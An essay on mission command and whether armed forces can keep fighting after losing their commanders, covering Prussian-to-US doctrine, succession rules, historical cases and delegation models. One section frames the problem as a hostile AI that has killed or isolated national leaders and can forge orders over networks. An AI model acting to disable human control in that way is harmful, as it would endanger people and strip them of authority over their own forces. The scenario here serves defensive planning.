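# Mission command and whether armed forces can fight on after losing their commanders

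## What a force loses when its commanders are lost

Under mission command, a superior gives subordinates a task and its purpose, and they choose the method. The approach derives from a Prussian and German tradition called Auftragstaktik, and the United States, Britain and other NATO members now teach it. Much of the case for it concerns speed, since the officer on the spot often sees a chance or a danger before headquarters does. It also bears on who would make decisions, and whether the force would keep fighting, if an enemy killed its top commanders or cut them off from it.

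What a force loses with its commanders depends on what they did and how many of them are gone. When a platoon loses its lieutenant, a sergeant is ready to take over. This kind of succession does not work as well for a country that loses its head of government, defence minister and senior generals in one night.

### The chain of command

An army is made up of units, each containing several smaller ones and each with one person in charge. The chain of command is the line of those people, from squad leader to head of state, along which orders travel down and reports travel up. The table shows the American version. Most of the unit sizes come from the U.S. Army's *Corps and Division Operations*. Those for the largest formation come from the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) on ground forces, a briefing paper for members of Congress.

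| Unit | Made up of | Soldiers, roughly | Usual leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | individual soldiers | 4 | Sergeant |
| Squad | 2–3 teams | 8–16 | Staff sergeant |
| Platoon | 2–4 squads | 16–44 | Lieutenant |
| Company | 3–5 platoons | 60–200 | Captain |
| Battalion | 3–5 companies | 300–1,000 | Lieutenant colonel |
| Brigade | 3 or more battalions | 1,500–3,200 | Colonel |
| Division | 3 brigades | 10,000–16,000 | Major general |
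| Corps | 2–5 divisions | 20,000–40,000 | Lieutenant general |
| Theatre army | one or more corps | 100,000–300,000 | General |

These numbers are approximate. The Congressional Research Service puts a brigade combat team, the army's standard fighting brigade, at 4,000 to 4,700 soldiers and a corps at up to 100,000.

Above the army's generals, the chain of command continues outside the army. By law it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense to a combatant commander, the officer who directs all US forces in a region or for a particular function. A squad leader in a full wartime army therefore has ten people above, one at each level. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, is not in the chain. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Department of Defense explains that the Chairman advises the President and commands no forces,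 so rank alone does not determine who comes next at the top.

### What a commander supplies

Command and control means the authority to direct a force, and the people, procedures and communications that commanders use to give and check that direction. The U.S. Army manual *Mission Command* (2019) assigns command to an individual, never to a headquarters or a committee. A commander's death can therefore deprive a force of several parts of command and control at once.

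The most obvious loss is the commander's decision-making. A commander picks a course of action and changes it when it stops working. Under mission command, subordinates do much of this themselves. But US commanders reserve some decisions for themselves, and when a commander is lost, nobody has the authority to make those decisions until someone succeeds to the post.

Coordination is harder for subordinates to replace. To get a division across a defended river, engineers, artillery and infantry must each arrive at the right time and place, and no single company can arrange that. The U.S. Army lists river crossings, helicopter assaults and breaches through obstacles among the operations that may need tight central control. It says junior leaders have far more room to act alone in a pursuit or an advance to find the enemy. The effect of losing the coordinator therefore depends on the kind of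 fighting. A force that is defending or fighting by ambush can probably manage without one for longer than a force in the middle of a large attack.

A force also loses its commander's legal authority. Soldiers must obey a commander because law and regulation attach that power to the rank and the post, and this separates a commander from a capable staff officer. The army distinguishes this official authority from personal authority, which soldiers grant to someone whose skill and character they trust. A successor can receive official authority immediately under a rule but has to earn personal authority anew.

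Commanders also allocate the force's troops and supplies. They give the main effort as much as they can and supporting efforts the minimum, so a unit on a quiet stretch of front may be deliberately left short of ammunition. A unit leader who thinks the shortage has become dangerous tells the commander, who sends more, changes the plan or accepts the risk. The commander also decides when to commit the reserve, the troops held back for a crisis or an opening. Once units lose contact with the commander, nobody can reallocate troops or supplies among them, and each is left with what it had that day.

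Finally, the force loses its commanders' power to stop subordinates from acting. The U.S. Army wants subordinates, where possible, to report what they intend to do and then go ahead unless the commander specifically refuses. While the radios work, the commander can veto a plan with little delay. When the radios fail, a subordinate who hears no refusal goes ahead anyway.

### Mission command and detailed command

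Under detailed command, subordinates carry out specific instructions and refer any changes to the one headquarters with the authority to decide, which then issues new orders.

Under mission command, subordinates receive a task and the commander's intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state. They also have delegated initiative, meaning they are authorized and expected to pursue that intent without new orders.

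*Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the US Marine Corps' 1996 command manual, describes detailed command as an attempt to obtain more certainty and mission command as an attempt to need less. In practice, commanders mix the two. The Marine Corps holds that detailed command functions poorly once something interrupts the flow of reports and orders, and that mission command suffers less because people who share an outlook can cooperate with few messages. This is plausible, but the argument is based on how information moves through an organization and isn't backed by measurements.

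The U.S. Army requires soldiers to depart from their orders when they cannot reach their commander and their orders no longer fit the situation. They must first consider whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the larger operation's coordination, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. Both judgments depend on knowing what other units are doing and what the commander wants, and this knowledge is good on the first day without contact but becomes less reliable after that.

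### Three kinds of loss

Decapitation is an attack meant to disable an organization by killing, capturing or isolating its leaders. The word covers situations that have little in common.

In the mildest case, one commander dies and another takes over. The rule that determines who takes over is called succession of command. The U.S. Army's 2020 regulation on command policy gives the post to the senior eligible soldier present, working down from officers through sergeants to privates if necessary. The successor does not have to wait to be appointed. Units also rehearse the handover. DVIDS (2022), the U.S. military's media service, quoted a platoon leader who had briefed the plan thoroughly enough that the others could "pick up where I left off".

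One American platoon twice had to replace a lost leader in a single morning. On 8 October 1918, the 82nd Division attacked in the Argonne forest in France, and German fire killed the platoon's leader, Lieutenant Kirby Stewart, early on. Sergeant Harry Parsons took command and sent Sergeant Bernard Early with a small party to get behind the machine guns that were holding up the advance. The party surprised and captured about 70 Germans before another machine gun killed six of the Americans and wounded three. Corporal Alvin York, the highest-ranking man not hit, took charge of the remaining seven, and they came back with 132 prisoners. The U.S. Army prints the story as a model, so the result is hardly typical, but the handovers were ordinary, since everyone nearby could see who was left to lead.

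Everything above the platoon was still there, however. The division still had a plan, which told Parsons what the attack was for, and there were American lines to march the prisoners back to. The regulation assumes the same thing. Under the U.S. Army's rules, a sergeant or private who takes over a unit that has lost all its officers holds only temporary command, until the next higher commander assigns somebody permanently. Except in urgent cases, a temporary commander may not change the previous commander's standing orders without permission from that same higher command. (A standing order is an instruction that stays in force until someone cancels it, and applies whenever its stated condition occurs.)

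Replacing the commander of a whole army also depends on surviving superiors. General Walton Walker, who commanded the US Eighth Army in Korea, died in a jeep accident on 23 December 1950, while his army was in retreat. The Army Chief of Staff telephoned General Matthew Ridgway in Virginia and sent him out to take over. Ridgway recalled in his memoirs that he planned to get General MacArthur's estimate and broad directives, hear the Eighth Army staff, and then visit the commanders in the field to judge their resolve for himself. Only then would he decide whether to hold or attack. He had one superior to appoint him, another to give him direction, and a working staff.

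A second kind of loss occurs when a unit is cut off from an intact headquarters, for example by jamming, encirclement or a broken radio. The commander is alive, the plan is still in force, and neighbouring units are presumably still following it, so the isolated unit mainly lacks information and supply. Its leader can reason about what the commander would want and hope to be corrected later. Mission command gives its clearest instructions for this situation. Succession matters only if troops have become separated from their own officers, in which case the U.S. Army again puts the senior person present in charge.

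Losing the whole top layer of command is far worse. Parsons could see that his lieutenant was dead, but surviving generals in scattered headquarters, with their communications down, may not know which of their colleagues are alive. Two of them could claim command in good faith, with no higher command to confirm either one. The dead leaders' standing orders stay in force, and no one can readily approve a change to them. Lower commanders also lack the powers that mattered most at the top. A corps commander who turns out to be the senior survivor does not gain control of another region's fuel or the right to agree a ceasefire. The regulation does let a senior officer command other units that join up or serve together with his own, but this is little help with forces a thousand miles away. For posts that need Senate confirmation, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act applies instead of the army's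 rule.

Succession does not always fail at this level. When the war with the United States and Israel began in February 2026, Iran lost its supreme leader and the head of the Revolutionary Guard, its parallel military force. According to PBS's *6 months in, Iran's leaders are defying the U.S.*, Ahmad Vahidi served as the Guard's acting commander from then until his confirmation in August, more than five months later. Vatanka (2026), in *Iran's New War Cabinet Is Really an Old One*, counted six top military and security posts that Iran formally filled within 48 hours that month. But a new commander still has to reach the units and get them to obey, which is harder than filling the post.

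### Three tests of resilience

Since commanders supply several different things, a force can keep some of them and lose others. Three tests help to keep these apart.

One is whether units keep acting. This is the easiest to observe, because an outsider can count missiles fired or positions held, but it is also easy to read too much into. A crew working through a prewar target list is acting, and might continue for weeks after the list has stopped making sense. On 1 March 2026, answering questions about attacks on Gulf states, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, described his country's military units as independent, somewhat isolated, and following general instructions issued in advance. One of the countries hit was Oman, which had been mediating for Iran, and Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) reports his statement that the attack there "was not our choice".

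That account needs some caution, because a minister has reasons to disown an attack on a mediator. If it is true, the units could still act, but not very coherently. Coherence here means that separate units serve a common purpose and do not undo each other's work. Understanding the commander's intent can provide part of this without any messages, but it cannot get supplies to the unit that needs them or let a unit know that its neighbour has withdrawn. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence research body, made a similar point about Iran in the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026). In his view, local commanders there knew what to do without orders but in practice still needed some kind of command infrastructure, perhaps field telephones or messengers.

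The remaining test is recall, a superior's ability to halt or redirect units that are already acting on their own authority. Recall requires a person whose authority the units recognize, a channel that reaches them, and a way for them to tell a real order from a false one. A leader may have the first without the others. This was perhaps true of Iran's president in March 2026, when dozens of attacks on Gulf countries followed his announcement of an order to stop, according to The National's *Iran's president says forces ordered to stop Gulf attacks* (2026).

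Authority that lets a unit fight on without headquarters can also make the unit harder to stop. Commanders can pre-delegate authority, which means giving subordinates advance permission to make decisions that commanders normally keep for themselves, usually for use if contact is lost. The U.S. Army allows commanders to put a time limit on the authority they delegate. Suppose that a unit's permission to attack lapses after three days unless headquarters renews it. The unit will then stop even if the war ends and no message gets through, but it will also stop if the enemy jams its radio for three days. Without a time limit, the unit could keep attacking despite the jamming, but it could also keep attacking after a ceasefire if the message never arrived.

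### A hostile AI as the enemy

Most thinking about these problems assumes a human enemy, but the same questions arise if the enemy is a hostile AI. Here that means an AI system, or many copies of one, that acts to disable human control and can plan against resistance. In the scenario considered here, it has killed or isolated the national leadership and most senior headquarters. Some military units and local authorities survive, with their weapons, supplies and last orders. They do not know how much of the chain of command above them still exists. They also cannot assume that a message arriving over a network, whether an order to attack or to cease fire, comes from a human. The question is whether mission command would let them keep resisting toward a common end while someone could still order them to stop.

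## What the doctrine says, from Prussia to the current US manual

The officers who developed mission command mainly wanted large, scattered armies to act quickly in situations that headquarters could not see. Their texts cover the case of a dead or unreachable commander from early on, but only as one of several in which a subordinate has to decide alone.

### Prussian and German texts, 1806 to 1933

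Napoleon crushed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. The reformers who rebuilt it, led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, created a general staff and gave officers a higher education. Armies had by then grown too large for one man to direct from a hilltop, and they marched in separate columns to find food and road space. *Initiative within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2013) traces the effect of these changes on Prussian drill regulations. Under the 1812 edition, soldiers who fought in loose order ahead of the main ranks already acted mostly on their own and needed judgment as well as marksmanship. The 1847 edition returned to more mechanical drill.

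Stahel (2025), in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, puts the real beginning of mission command in 1858. That December, the regent, Prince William, told his generals to oppose superiors who intervened too early in their subordinates' work, because such intervention kept subordinates from learning independence. Prince Friedrich Karl, a corps commander who put the order into practice, recorded a story about a staff officer who had calmly carried out an instruction. A general told the officer that the king had given him that position so that he would know when to disobey.

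Helmuth von Moltke, then acting chief of the general staff, objected the same year to the amount of paperwork officers produced at the annual staff war games. The historian Jörg Muth, in *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* (2016), quotes Moltke's rule that an order should contain only what subordinates cannot work out for themselves. In his 1869 instructions for the commanders of large units, Moltke applied the rule to the whole hierarchy, so that orders became shorter and more general at each higher level of command. He also warned officers that they would often have no orders and would have to act on what they understood their superior to intend.

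The general staff taught this with examples. At Königgrätz in July 1866, where Prussia beat Austria, General von Bonin had permission to advance before his superior's orders arrived, but he waited for them. His leading troops reached the fighting at half past four in the afternoon. General von Alvensleben marched his guards towards the sound of the guns without orders. Around noon he relieved Prussian units that were close to defeat, and he received Prussia's highest decoration for bravery.

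The drill regulations of 1888 extended the approach to small units as a general rule. Battalion commanders gave their companies missions, let them choose the method, and stepped in only when an obvious mistake might pull the battle in the wrong direction. The army punished officers who broke the rules for parade drill but only instructed those who misunderstood the part on battle. In the foreword, Wilhelm II threatened to retire anyone who narrowed the freedom the regulations gave.

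The 1906 edition came closer to addressing the loss of commanders by requiring sergeants and corporals to take over their officers' role if the situation demanded it. Subordinates also had to disobey or alter an order if the person who gave it could not have seen the circumstances well enough, or if events had made it out of date. They had to report the change and bore full responsibility for it.

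Sonnenberger thinks the training behind these texts worked. Accounts of Prussia's wars regularly describe battalions and regiments that lost most or all of their officers, but seldom say that those units collapsed. This evidence is rather weak because it rests on an absence of reports, Prussia won the wars of 1864 to 1871, and the neighbouring units and the generals were usually still in place.

The German army adopted a more radical rule during the First World War. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg estimated that under battle conditions a message took eight to ten hours to travel from the front line to a divisional headquarters, and a reply would take just as long. From the winter of 1916–17 the army therefore let the battalion commander at the front decide for himself whether to withdraw or counter-attack. He also took command of any reinforcements that arrived in his sector, even if their leader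 outranked him. Isolated survivors would need a similar rule to settle who is in charge without contacting headquarters.

*Truppenführung*, the German army's 1933 manual on leading troops, kept Moltke's rule about the content of orders and warned commanders not to slow an attack with too much detail. Like the 1906 and 1921 texts, it taught officers that doing nothing was a worse fault than choosing the wrong action.

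### The dispute over German practice

Historians disagree about how old and how widely accepted this approach was. Robert Citino describes an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945, and Muth also traces it back that far. Stephan Leistenschneider, whose research Stahel summarizes, found that it was new and contested. The "normal-tacticians", a group of conservative officers, wanted binding, uniform procedures because they feared that complicated infantry attacks would break down if every junior leader improvised. The argument continued into the twentieth century.

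How often officers used their freedom is also in doubt. Muth credits Auftragstaktik with the German army's tactical superiority in most battles of the Second World War. He cites an Allied intelligence report on a position that an American regiment needed three days, heavy artillery and air support to take. The defenders were the remains of three broken units, and a 22-year-old lieutenant had been in command for two days because all his superiors were dead.

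Marco Sigg studied three German divisions in that war and found little independent action at the lower levels. Commanders had better radios and led from near the front, so they could direct their subordinates closely. In 1944 a head of training put the proportions at 95 per cent following orders and 5 per cent deviating from them. Stahel notes that Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so the result may not hold for the fast advances of earlier years.

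Sigg's evidence is more systematic, but it doesn't rule out the lieutenant's case. Officers with working radios and living superiors had little reason to act alone, but some could still do so when they had to. If that is right, independence was more an ability for emergencies than a daily habit, and it would help a force that loses its commanders. A single intelligence report can't establish this, though.

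Sigg found the opposite problem among senior commanders. They used their freedom to go well beyond their orders, and sometimes against them, out of ambition and rivalry. Some defended what they had wanted to do anyway by citing their orders to destroy the enemy, a purpose broad enough to justify almost any action.

### Adoption from the 1980s

American officers had read German manuals for a century, and the US Army's 1905 regulations already advised against detailed instructions when orders would take a long time to arrive. The formal revival came in the 1980s, when NATO planned to fight larger Soviet forces in Germany and wanted to make decisions faster than they did. The US Army made initiative a central tenet of its operations manual in 1982, and the British Army adopted mission command later in the decade. Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern (2026), in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission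 Command Principles*, read the 1993 edition of the American manual as a further correction toward mission command after the operations of the preceding years. The current US manual implements a NATO standardization agreement on the command of allied land forces.

In 2012 the US Army dropped the term "command and control" and used "mission command" for the philosophy, the staff function and the supporting system. This caused confusion. In 2019 the army revised the doctrine in light of lessons since 2012 (Stenson and Crisco, 2019, *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*) and restored "command and control" as the name for the general activity. The 2019 edition appears to be the latest. An unofficial draft list from the US Army in Europe and Africa still gave it as the edition in force in March 2026 (USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team, 2026, *ARCH CDA CANON ADP CROSSWALK*).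 In May 2026 the army presented a separate doctrine note on command posts (Stenson, 2026, *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes*).

The American version differs from the German one. Sonnenberger, a German officer, finds American orders more detailed and restrictive, setting several tasks for each unit while German orders set the bare minimum. German officers also have a test for departing from their orders, which is whether their commander would have given the same mission had he known how things would develop.

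Sonnenberger also describes initiative that goes beyond the commander's intent. An officer might see an opportunity the superior never imagined, or realize that continuing would destroy the unit for almost nothing. Neither army's doctrine spells this out, but he considers it a logical extension of the German test. For the US Army, the intent sets the limits of initiative. If a whole campaign has collapsed and the intent with it, American subordinates may find new means but have no clear permission to choose a new purpose.

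The Royal Australian Air Force lists works in which Citino questions whether mission command can exist outside the German tradition and Eitan Shamir argues that no military can fully embrace it. According to Stahel, the older German army judged mission command by military results alone, whereas today's Bundeswehr ties it to law, ethics and the image of the soldier as a citizen in uniform.

### The seven principles without the commander

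The U.S. Army justifies mission command mainly on the grounds that no one person can know enough to make every important decision or keep up with the number of them. The manual lists lost communications as one reason for subordinates to act, along with obsolete orders and fleeting opportunities. *How the Army Fights* (2026), the Army's newest warfighting guidance, also emphasizes speed. The manual's seven principles therefore need some adapting before they apply to a force that has lost its commander.

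Competence probably lasts best, since soldiers keep what they have practised even when their leaders are killed, but it declines as trained people die. German officers who led from the front, as their command culture expected, died in large numbers. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the infantry brigades of one armoured division reported officer casualties of 50 per cent.

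A force loses some of its mutual trust when it loses a commander. Subordinates take the initiative more readily when they believe their commander will back them whatever the outcome, and a successor has not promised them that support. But trust between neighbouring commanders survives, and the U.S. Army relies on it to help them coordinate without detailed instructions from above.

Common schooling and a common professional vocabulary create a lasting shared understanding that lets strangers in a hastily assembled unit work together. But the army calls shared understanding of the current situation perishable, and expects commanders to keep renewing it by talking to their subordinates.

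The commander's intent is a brief paragraph that states the purpose and end state and may also name the key tasks that the force as a whole must perform. People two levels down can remember it without the written order, so they can still follow it after the commander dies, although the commander can no longer revise it.

Mission orders state the results to achieve but not the method. They also record each unit's task, so survivors can look up what a neighbouring unit was told to do and make a fair guess at where it has gone. Boundaries and checkpoints on the map help them avoid shooting at each other.

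Under disciplined initiative, the manual's term for delegated initiative, subordinates can't use a loss of radio contact as an excuse to wait. They must also report the new situation as soon as possible. A commander's successor would use those reports to learn what the units have been doing and begin to regain control of them.

Risk acceptance is harder to carry over to units that have lost their commander. The U.S. Army distinguishes it from gambling, which means deciding without reasonable information about the outcome. Isolated leaders know less about the rest of the battle than their commander did, so they may not realize that a bold move that was once a sensible risk has become a gamble.

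### Training two levels up

German officers are often said to have trained for the post two levels above their own, so that a platoon leader practised the decisions of a battalion commander. This suited the German army after 1919, when the Treaty of Versailles limited it to 100,000 men and its leaders wanted a core that could expand. German schools had the means for such training. Muth describes role-playing exercises, free war games and cases that forced students to make a decision, all of which weeded out the slow and the hesitant. In 1906, the head of the general staff's historical section had argued that initiative was sound only in officers who learned early in their careers how larger units operate.

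Under US doctrine, each commander's intent has to fit within the intent of the commander two levels up, and subordinates should understand both. A lieutenant who knows what the battalion commander wants can keep a platoon useful after losing contact. But if the captain and the battalion commander are both dead, somebody has to run the battalion, and that takes practice at the job as well as knowledge of the intent.

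Neither kind of preparation provides a staff or a working radio. Both kinds also don't extend to the highest levels of command, because no general rehearses the decisions of the Secretary of Defense or the President.

### A river crossing ordered in two ways

German officers thought carefully about how to word orders. Spohn (1907), in *Commander's Intent*, part of an article on the art of command, advised them to write every order as if no messenger with a correction could get through. He compared telling an advance guard to delay the enemy with telling it to occupy a particular hill and fight from there. If the hill was too far from the enemy, the troops would waste their ammunition, and if it was too close, they would have to attack or retreat. An officer ordered to occupy the hill might have to disobey to do any good.

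The same point applies to a river crossing. Suppose a battalion has to cross at night, ahead of its division. Its commander could give one of the companies a detailed order:

> A Company leaves the wood at hour one and moves by the east track. It crosses Mill Bridge at hour four, behind the tanks, and occupies Hill 40 by hour six, facing north. Artillery fires on the north bank until hour four. Refer any change to battalion headquarters.

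The commander could also write a mission order:

> The division attacks the town at dawn. Our purpose is to stop enemy reserves from reaching the town along the north road before then. By dawn I want the road closed and the battalion positioned to keep it closed. A Company seizes Mill Bridge so that the anti-tank platoon can reach the road. Artillery fires on the north bank until hour four. Stay west of the church, where the next battalion's sector begins.

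At hour three, shellfire kills the battalion commander and cuts communications, and the enemy blows up the bridge. The captain of A Company is on the south bank with 120 soldiers.

| What the captain needs to know | From the detailed order | From the mission order |
|---|---|---|
| Is there still a reason to cross? | Unclear: the hill may have mattered only for guarding the bridge | Yes, if the road is still open to the enemy |
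| May the company cross elsewhere? | Only with approval, which nobody can give | Yes, west of the church |
| If there are only a few boats, who goes first? | No guidance | Enough infantry to protect the landing, then the anti-tank weapons |
| Will artillery cover a later crossing? | Not known after hour four | Not known after hour four |
| Has another unit already closed the road? | Not known | Not known |
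| What should happen after dawn? | No guidance | Keep the road closed, with no word on when to stop |

The mission order lets the captain look for a ford or boats, or fire on the road from the south bank if it is within range. But the captain can't tell from the order whether the division still means to attack, or how many casualties the commander would have accepted. If the division has called off the assault because the bridge is gone, the company could suffer heavy casualties closing a road that no longer matters. Boats and bridging equipment may also belong to the brigade, and the captain can't obtain them just by knowing the intent.

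The detailed order would have worked quite well if the commander had died and the bridge had survived. Each company could have followed the timetable for another three hours, and the tanks and infantry would have met at the right moment. The order fails when the situation changes and the person who could approve a new plan is gone. A badly written mission order would fail too. If it gave the purpose only as "to seize Mill Bridge", the captain would know little more than before.

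A single order can be detailed in one part and open in another. For a helicopter assault, the U.S. Army wants exact timing for the flight and landing but less detail for what follows on the ground. The same approach suits a river crossing.

### The case against extreme decentralization

Some officers would leave far more decisions to subordinates. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process And Mission Command* contains the purist argument that only the commander's intent should be central. Russian commanders also leave execution to subordinates, so a looser definition of mission command would include almost any army.

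Lythgoe (2020) argues in *Beyond Auftragstaktik* that this misreads the German record and is dangerous. His main example is the crossing of the Meuse at Sedan in May 1940, which admirers of Auftragstaktik often cite. General Heinz Guderian's corps had planned and rehearsed river crossings before the campaign, and one of its divisions issued a detailed timetable for supporting fire. That division broke through and pressed on during the night without orders, while the French held up the divisions on either side. By morning it occupied a narrow strip of ground with little more than an infantry brigade and no tanks. Guderian hurried back to the river and had his staff rush a tank regiment across, which reached a ridge that both sides needed just before the French counter-attack did. The division's initiative created the opening, but holding it required a corps commander with authority over the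 crossing.

In the 1956 Suez war, Israeli brigades fought almost independently, with little more than mission orders. Only some succeeded. They failed to support one another, and Israeli units often fired on their own side. For the 1967 war, the army gave divisions and higher commanders more power to coordinate, and the results were far better. One division improvised its way along the Sinai coast while another carried out a tightly controlled attack on a fortified position. Lythgoe attributes the improvement largely to the change in how the army was commanded. That is plausible, but the two wars also differed in many other ways, including equipment and the enemy's readiness.

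Lythgoe's argument about time is the most relevant to decapitation. A shared intent coordinates units because everyone starts with roughly the same picture of the battle. As events depart from that picture, each unit adjusts to what it can see, and the units' actions stop fitting together unless someone updates the picture. Lythgoe compares this to a short half-life but does not estimate its length.

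The US manual partly addresses this criticism. The U.S. Army defines mission command as decentralized execution "appropriate to the situation" and tells commanders to tighten or relax control according to the enemy, the need for coordination, the risk, and how well trained and trusted their subordinates are. Lythgoe objects that commanders who try to balance control and decentralization tend to keep too much control, because they distrust their subordinates or dislike risk. He would have them alternate continually between the two: coordinate the force, share the updated picture of the situation, let subordinates act, then collect their reports and begin again.

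Both the manual's answer and Lythgoe's remedy require a commander who is alive and in contact with subordinates. In August 1870, the Prussian General Steinmetz attacked the French head-on at Spicheren instead of moving around their flank. He blocked roads that another Prussian army needed and, as Sonnenberger recounts, ruined the plan to encircle the French near the border. Moltke was then able to put the armies involved under direct orders for about a week, after which he gave them back their freedom of action. If the royal headquarters had been lost, Steinmetz could have gone on attacking, and nobody would have had the authority to bring the armies back to a common plan.

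## Models of central and delegated decisions

Steinmetz could see the French in front of him, and Moltke knew where the other armies should be. Economists have studied the same tension in firms, where a branch manager knows the local market and headquarters knows what the other branches are doing. Their models leave out combat, but they make precise what an organization gains and loses when it delegates.

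### Adapting to local conditions and acting together

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's team theory, published in 1972, was the first attempt by economists to explain decisions inside firms. It assumes that everyone wants the same result, but that each person knows something different and sharing this knowledge is costly. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, drop the assumption of a common goal. In their model a firm has two divisions, and each manager privately learns the local conditions, θ. Someone must then make a decision, d, for each division. The first division's profit is

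K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)²

K₁ is the most the division can earn. The first squared term is the adaptation loss, which grows as the decision moves away from the one that best suits local conditions. The second is the coordination loss, which grows as the two divisions' decisions move apart, and δ sets how much weight it gets. For two battalions choosing when to attack, θ would be the best hour on each battalion's own ground, and the coordination loss would be what they lose by attacking at different times.

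Another variable, λ, measures how far managers favour their own division. It runs from ½, for a manager who values both divisions equally, to 1, for a manager who cares only about their own. Under centralization, both managers report to headquarters, which makes both decisions. Under decentralization, the managers talk to each other and then each makes their own decision.

Alonso and colleagues proved that if the managers' bias (λ) is below 17/28, or about 0.61, delegation does better than centralization however much coordination matters (δ). Centralization does better only if coordination matters a lot and the managers are strongly biased.

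The reason is that managers who expect headquarters to impose a compromise exaggerate their needs, and they exaggerate more as coordination becomes more important. Managers who deal with each other directly exaggerate less as it becomes more important, because each is more willing to act on what the other says. Alfred Sloan ran General Motors somewhat like this in the 1920s. He left the divisions in charge of their own affairs and set up a committee where their engineers could exchange ideas.

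This result depends on the managers being able to talk, but an enemy who destroys a headquarters may also cut the links between neighbouring units. Patrick Bolton and Joseph Farrell ruled out communication in a 1990 model of firms entering a market. Decentralization worked well for selecting a low-cost firm to enter, but it also caused delay and duplicated effort. In the same way, two companies of soldiers cut off from each other could each wait for the other to attack the enemy, or both go for the same bridge.

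Alonso and colleagues do not work out the case of two managers who share a goal but have no contact, though their formula can be applied to it. Suppose two battalions have a planned time of attack and δ is 1. The best time to attack on each battalion's ground is typically about an hour earlier or later than planned.

| What each commander does | Average combined loss |
|---|---|
| Keeps to the planned hour | 2.0 |
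| Attacks at the best hour for that battalion | 4.0 |
| Moves a third of the way from the planned hour to the best local hour | 1.3 |
| Shares everything with the other and agrees the best pair of times | 0.8 |

Commanders without contact do best to move a fraction 1/(1 + 2δ) of the way from the last common plan towards the action that suits local conditions. When δ is 10, that is about 5 per cent. Isolated commanders whose task depends heavily on their neighbours should therefore stay close to the plan, even if they have the authority to depart from it. But the calculation assumes that the plan is still right on average, and Lythgoe's argument about time implies that this becomes less likely the longer they are cut off.

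### Initiative and control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Superiors who know too little about a proposal usually approve it for fear of choosing something worse, which gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

In their model a superior and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction of that, αB. If the superior has the final say, the superior's expected gain, before the cost of the effort, is

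EB + (1 − E)eαB

A superior who learns more about the possible projects overrules the subordinate more often, so the subordinate has less reason to investigate them and puts in less effort. Delegation raises the subordinate's effort, but the superior loses control over which project goes ahead.

If an enemy kills the superior, E falls to zero and only eαB is left, where e is the chance that subordinates find a good course of action and α is how closely their aims match the dead commander's. If they find a workable course 80 per cent of the time, but their choices are worth only half as much to the commander as the best one, the force keeps 40 per cent of B. Sigg's ambitious generals had plenty of initiative, but their aims matched their superior's poorly (a low α).

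The model also suggests that delegation on the day of the attack would come too late to help much. Officers who have always expected headquarters to overrule them have had little reason to inform themselves, and they would still lack that knowledge when given authority. Aghion and Tirole wrote about firms, so this extension to war is tentative, but it fits the Prussian regent's complaint of 1858 about superiors who intervened too early.

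### Four units and one chain of command

Delegation protects units against failures in the chain that carries their orders. In an example with invented numbers, an order has to reach four units through one shared chain of three links, such as a headquarters, a relay station and a radio network. All four units act together if every link works, but a single failure keeps the order from all of them. If each link works with probability 0.95, the order gets through with probability 0.95³, or 0.86. At 0.7 per link, the figure is 0.34.

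Now suppose that no order comes, and that each unit acts on the commander's intent with probability 0.8, independently of the others.

| Outcome | Shared chain, 0.95 per link | Shared chain, 0.7 per link | Independent action on intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one unit acts | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.998 |
| At least three act | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| All four act | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Average number acting | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

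Delegation makes it almost certain that some unit acts, but it is much worse at getting every unit to act. Each unit would have to act with probability 0.96 for delegation to match the good chain's 0.86. The gap widens as units are added, and with twenty units, all of them would act on intent only about 1 per cent of the time. Delegation therefore suits an ambush or a raid, which needs only one or two units. An attack that needs every unit is more likely to succeed through the chain, unless the chain is quite unreliable. With four units, the two methods are equally likely to get every unit to act when each link in the chain works about 74 per cent of the time.

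Even the 0.41 is too high, because four units that all decide to attack may do so on different days. An observer who only counts attacks could miss this. In Bilar's (2026) simulation of Iranian missile units, launch rates did not show whether commanders were still directing the units.

Mission command normally uses both methods: units follow orders while they arrive and act on the commander's intent when they don't. In the example, if each link in the chain works with probability 0.7 and each unit's backup works with probability 0.8, all four units act with probability 0.61, well above the figure for either method alone. Decapitation removes the chain and lowers the probability to 0.41.

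### When every unit misunderstands

The 0.998 figure depends on the four units failing independently, which is doubtful because they all work from the same statement of the commander's intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) quotes Australian doctrine that treats this intent as a necessary condition for mission command. If the commander words it badly or bases it on a false picture of the enemy, every unit will act on the same mistake.

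Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of such a shared error, and that each unit's overall chance of acting as the commander wanted is still 0.8. The probability that at least one unit does so falls from 0.998 to 0.90. The risk of total failure therefore rises from about 1 in 600 to about 1 in 10, and adding more units cannot bring it below 1 in 10. The probability that all four act correctly rises from 0.41 to 0.56, because failures now tend to occur together, leaving more cases in which no unit fails.

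Nor does a shared misunderstanding necessarily leave the units idle. They might all attack the wrong town with great energy.

Armies try to catch such errors in advance. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025) describes the confirmation briefing, in which subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent and explain their own plans. This should expose a captain who has misheard, or wording that listeners interpret differently. It is less likely to expose a false belief shared by the commander and all the captains.

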